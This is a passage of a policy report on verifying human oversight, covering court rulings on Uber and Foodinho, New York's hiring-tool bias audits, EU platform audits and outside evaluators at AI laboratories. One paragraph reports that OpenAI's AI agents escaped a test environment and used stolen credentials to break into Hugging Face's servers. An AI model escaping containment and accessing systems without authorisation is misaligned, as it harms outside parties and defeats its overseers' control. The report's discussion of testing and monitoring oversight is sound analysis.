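Companies can have a legal reason to exaggerate human involvement, since some rights under EU data protection law apply only to fully automated decisions. Uber blocked several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. It said the decisions were not fully automated because members of a specialist risk team had investigated and made them. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

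The appeal court looked for signs that Uber's staff had made a real decision. The staff had worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to give their side in person. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The court expected Uber to support its claim and found its evidence insufficient, so it did not have to test the reviewers or prove that they had approved every recommendation.

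The two courts had the same legal power to decide but required different amounts of proof. A market surveillance authority could make a similar choice under the AI Act. If it accepts a statement that trained recruiters review every ranking, a company can pass without evidence. If it asks who the recruiters were, what they saw, how long they took and how often they changed the result, the company will find it much harder to defend a symbolic reviewer.

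The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' requests for information from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Dutch courts treated Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions because no person had a meaningful part in them. The companies had to explain the main factors behind such decisions. But Uber did not give two drivers the information it owed them, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

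Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its power to inspect companies to examine Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, and fined it €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho's software scored couriers and used the scores to decide who could book the best shifts. The Garante found that couriers had no proper way to contest these decisions or have a person review them.

In November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million. It had opened the case after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery in 2022 and the company sent a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Anyone who knew he had died and read the message would have stopped it. This was only one case, but the Garante's wider investigation again found automated decisions without an adequate right to human intervention, three years after the first fine.

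A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may help verifiers get such records. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the company that made the assessment withheld information about it, citing trade secrets. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data. A company that believes the information is a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

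These rulings are better at exposing absent or powerless reviewers than at proving that reviewers are effective. A seeded-error test could show whether Uber's reviewers would have noticed a false accusation of fraud, but none of these courts and authorities needed one for its ruling.

### Which failures could have come out earlier

Many of the failures did not have to wait for real use:

| Case | What a test or inspection beforehand could show | What only longer use could show |
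|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | How pilots respond when the faulty sensor sets off all its alarms | How often sensors fail in service |
| Autopilot recall | Whether warnings start earlier after the update | Whether drivers stay attentive over months |
| Tesla's system in Europe | How quickly ordinary drivers correct a planted error | Whether they react more slowly once they trust the car |
| Uber and Foodinho | Whether reviewers have the knowledge, authority and information to reverse a decision | How often they reverse wrong decisions |

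Public bodies performed very differently. The FAA had the legal power to demand a better simulation but did not use it, while the RDW ran its own tests and the Garante carried out inspections. Access helped little when a verifier lacked the staff or motive to use it. Private verifiers played almost no part in these cases, so the cases cannot show whether a notified body would have done better or worse.

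Reviewers seem to have benefited from not having given the original approval. The NTSB had not certified the 737 MAX, so it had no decision of its own to defend. France and Germany had not approved Tesla's system, and they obtained changes to it. But the NTSB was also working after the crashes, when the flight recorders showed exactly which alarms had sounded. Before the crashes, it would have had to think of that combination of alarms itself.

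The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators look closely at an assumption about pilots after two aircraft have crashed but hardly ever at one that has held for 20 years. The failures do not show how often claims that a person will step in are false. To estimate that, a regulator would have to test a random selection of approved systems with the people who normally oversee them, including systems that nobody has complained about.

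## What have third-party auditors of AI systems managed to check?

Third-party auditors have mostly checked what AI systems produce and whether companies follow set procedures. The best-documented scheme, New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools, does not require the auditor to check whether recruiters correct a tool's mistakes. An employer can avoid the audit by claiming that its recruiters make the real decisions. Auditors of large online platforms in the EU must check some claims about human staff, but need not report how many errors those staff catch. At AI laboratories, outside evaluators depend heavily on the company's cooperation.

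### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

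The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool picks applicants, the auditor works out what share of each group it selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor works out what share of each group scores above the median. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most successful group gives its "impact ratio". In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

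impact ratio for women = 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers don't have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

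The calculation uses only the tool's output, before a recruiter acts on it. The ratio would still be 0.8 if a recruiter reinstated ten women whom the tool had wrongly rejected, or turned down half of the women it had selected. The audit therefore can't show whether human review makes hiring fairer, which Gaudeul and colleagues tested in their experiment with recruiters and bankers.

Even as a measure of the tool, the ratio can be unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and had to leave them out. Suppose that in the example the tool also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, and that all of them were women:

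| The 20 unknown applicants | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 120 (33%) | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 60 of 120 (50%) | 1.00 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

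Some audits had an even weaker basis. Auditors can use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants, and the city set no requirements for that data. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the result had nothing to do with the tool. One auditor awarded "passes" even where it lacked data on the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

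Gerchick and colleagues describe no audit that observed recruiters or measured how many of a tool's mistakes the recruiters caught. They suggest that future audits examine how hiring tools interact with the people who make decisions.

### How a claim of human judgement can avoid the audit

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer does one of three things:

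- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 35% and work experience 25%, the law covers the tool. If the employer instead gives the score 35% and the rating 40%, the law doesn't cover the same tool and the employer needs no audit, provided that the score doesn't overrule anyone.

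The official weights may also differ from the real ones. A recruiter who sees the tool's score before rating an applicant may simply follow it, which would give the tool far more influence than 35%. An auditor could measure this by showing recruiters the same applications with different scores and recording how much their ratings changed. This would test both whether the law applies and whether the recruiters exercise independent judgement. But under the law, the employer decides whether the tool is covered, and the auditor usually starts work only after the employer has decided that it is.

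The EU AI Act also lets a provider exempt itself if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendment, the provider must still document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the document. They can therefore find the providers that have exempted themselves, which New York's law doesn't make possible.

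### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the New York law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have sent applicants the notice by email. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The sample was also narrow, consisting largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

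Some employers said on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because a tool can still count for more than any other factor. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

The audits that employers published may give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue. But they did not hide every bad result. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

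### What the city missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

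This was in effect a second check of a government agency's work. Some of the 17 may not be violations, and several may concern the same company. Still, the agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its staff probably missed problems they could have found.

The agency also depended on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. Applicants would have struggled to complain anyway, because few could know that a tool had rejected them or how much it had influenced the decision.

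After the review, the agency agreed to interview people and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools "where appropriate". Interviews with recruiters could reveal that they never see the applications a tool rejects. To find out how many good applicants recruiters miss as a result, the agency would also need someone to reassess a sample of the rejected applications.

The agency now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. However, most of the enforcement the firm describes concerns prices and subscriptions.

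### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms. Under Article 37, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes the auditor's task as assessing compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a standard also used in financial auditing.

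The auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform must then act on these recommendations (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). This gives the audits more force than New York's audits, in which a bad ratio has no direct consequences.

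Large accounting firms carried out several of the first audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines four reports from late 2024, lists EY as the auditor of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG as the auditor of TikTok. One requirement it considers is that platforms give users meaningful control over the systems that recommend content. An audit of that control would examine what users can choose, not whether the platform's staff can stop a system that goes wrong.

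Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, for instance about a deleted post, so that software doesn't decide alone. An auditor could test the staff by planting wrongly deleted posts among the complaints. Article 37 doesn't require the audit report to include such a test, so a positive opinion alone would not show that the staff catch mistakes.

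According to a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, these audits are part of the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems built into a very large platform or search engine. The other parts are the platform's own risk assessment and its measures to reduce those risks. The AI Office can still investigate such a system under the Act.

Suppose a large professional network adds an AI tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission would look first at what the network and its auditor had reported about the tool's risks. But the people overseeing the tool are recruiters at thousands of other companies, and the network's auditor has no general right to visit them.

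The recital also allows officials to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit revealed that human oversight was failing, the AI Office might therefore need the company's consent to use the evidence, or have to collect it again.

### Evaluators at AI laboratories

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models also use outside evaluators, who can learn more or less depending on their access. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only give the model inputs and see its outputs, while one with "white-box" access can also examine its internal workings. Gerchick and colleagues describe a compromise in which the evaluator runs whatever tests it likes through a remote connection but never sees the model's weights, the secret numbers that make up the model.

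All of these concern access to the model. To check human oversight at a laboratory, an evaluator also needs access to the staff who monitor the AI agents there. The evaluator would have to see which alerts the staff receive, how quickly they respond and whether they have the authority to shut an agent down. To measure how many problems the staff catch, the evaluator would need permission to plant some.

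In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. An investigation of this kind can establish when people noticed the problem and what they did about it, but one incident isn't enough to determine how often they would notice similar problems.

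OpenAI also decided whom to bring in, and a dispute that autumn raised questions about how freely its staff could talk to the evaluator. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

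ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports differing accounts from the two sides. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

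OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A laboratory has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that could help someone steal a model, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make an evaluator's work harder, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

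A written agreement could reduce this problem by stating which information employees may share, letting them speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and having someone outside the company settle disputes. The most useful witness on human oversight may be an engineer who ignored an alert because the previous 50 had been false. That engineer is unlikely to come forward if they could lose their job for it.

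### Evaluators inside the company and accredited verifiers

The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. A monitor who works there every day could see things that a visitor would miss, such as staff approving agents' actions late in the evening without reading them. Monitors could also plant faults throughout the year, so that staff would not know when they were being tested.

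But such a monitor could become less critical over time, like an auditor who returns every year. If the company also pays the monitor and can end the arrangement, the monitor starts to resemble the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The company would find it harder to dismiss a monitor employed by the government, but the government would have to find people with rare and well-paid skills. Either kind of monitor would see only the laboratory's own staff, and not the nurses elsewhere who use a product built on its model.

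A state could also accredit private verifiers. In 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient organisation if they could. A carelessly issued certificate would be more harmful than none, because an injured person could find it harder to win compensation.

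Accreditation would address a weakness in New York, where the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. The law bars anyone from auditing a tool if they work for the employer or the tool's vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. It doesn't require auditors to prove any skill. Accreditation could test for skill, for example by asking applicants to audit a tool with known faults. To be useful for human oversight, the test would have to include people as well as software.

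### The case for third-party auditors

The main argument for third-party auditors is that they can specialise. A firm that tests overseers every week would learn how to plant realistic faults, recruit nurses from the rota and spot a staged demonstration. A national authority that investigates one triage system a year would get less practice. New York's experience supports the worry that public authorities lack expertise, because the city did not even consult its own technology office. It doesn't show that private auditors are better, because some of them produced the faulty audits that the city failed to detect.

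Outside evaluators can also start quickly when a company invites them. METR published its report within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Office has twice that long just to answer a national authority's request. But an evaluator without legal powers can also be slow if the company hesitates to hand over the evidence.

A private auditor can work in several countries under similar contracts. It could, for example, test nurses in five countries with the same set of planted faults. If nurses everywhere missed the same ones, the likely cause would be the provider's screen design, but if only one hospital did badly, its training or staffing would deserve a closer look. A national authority would need help from its counterparts to make that comparison, because its inspectors' powers end at the border.

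Cen and Alur (2024), who support auditing with conditions, point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor with that much freedom, whose client wants a cheap report, could check human oversight only by reading the training manual.

Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to give auditors better access, set rules for turning results into a verdict, and make companies submit their audits to a public register that keeps old versions. They also want companies to register a satisfactory audit before using a tool, and an agency to visibly punish those that don't. They mention licensing auditors and stopping companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion as further safeguards. They concede that many of their recommendations would be hard to carry out,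 and that even all of them together would probably not be enough.
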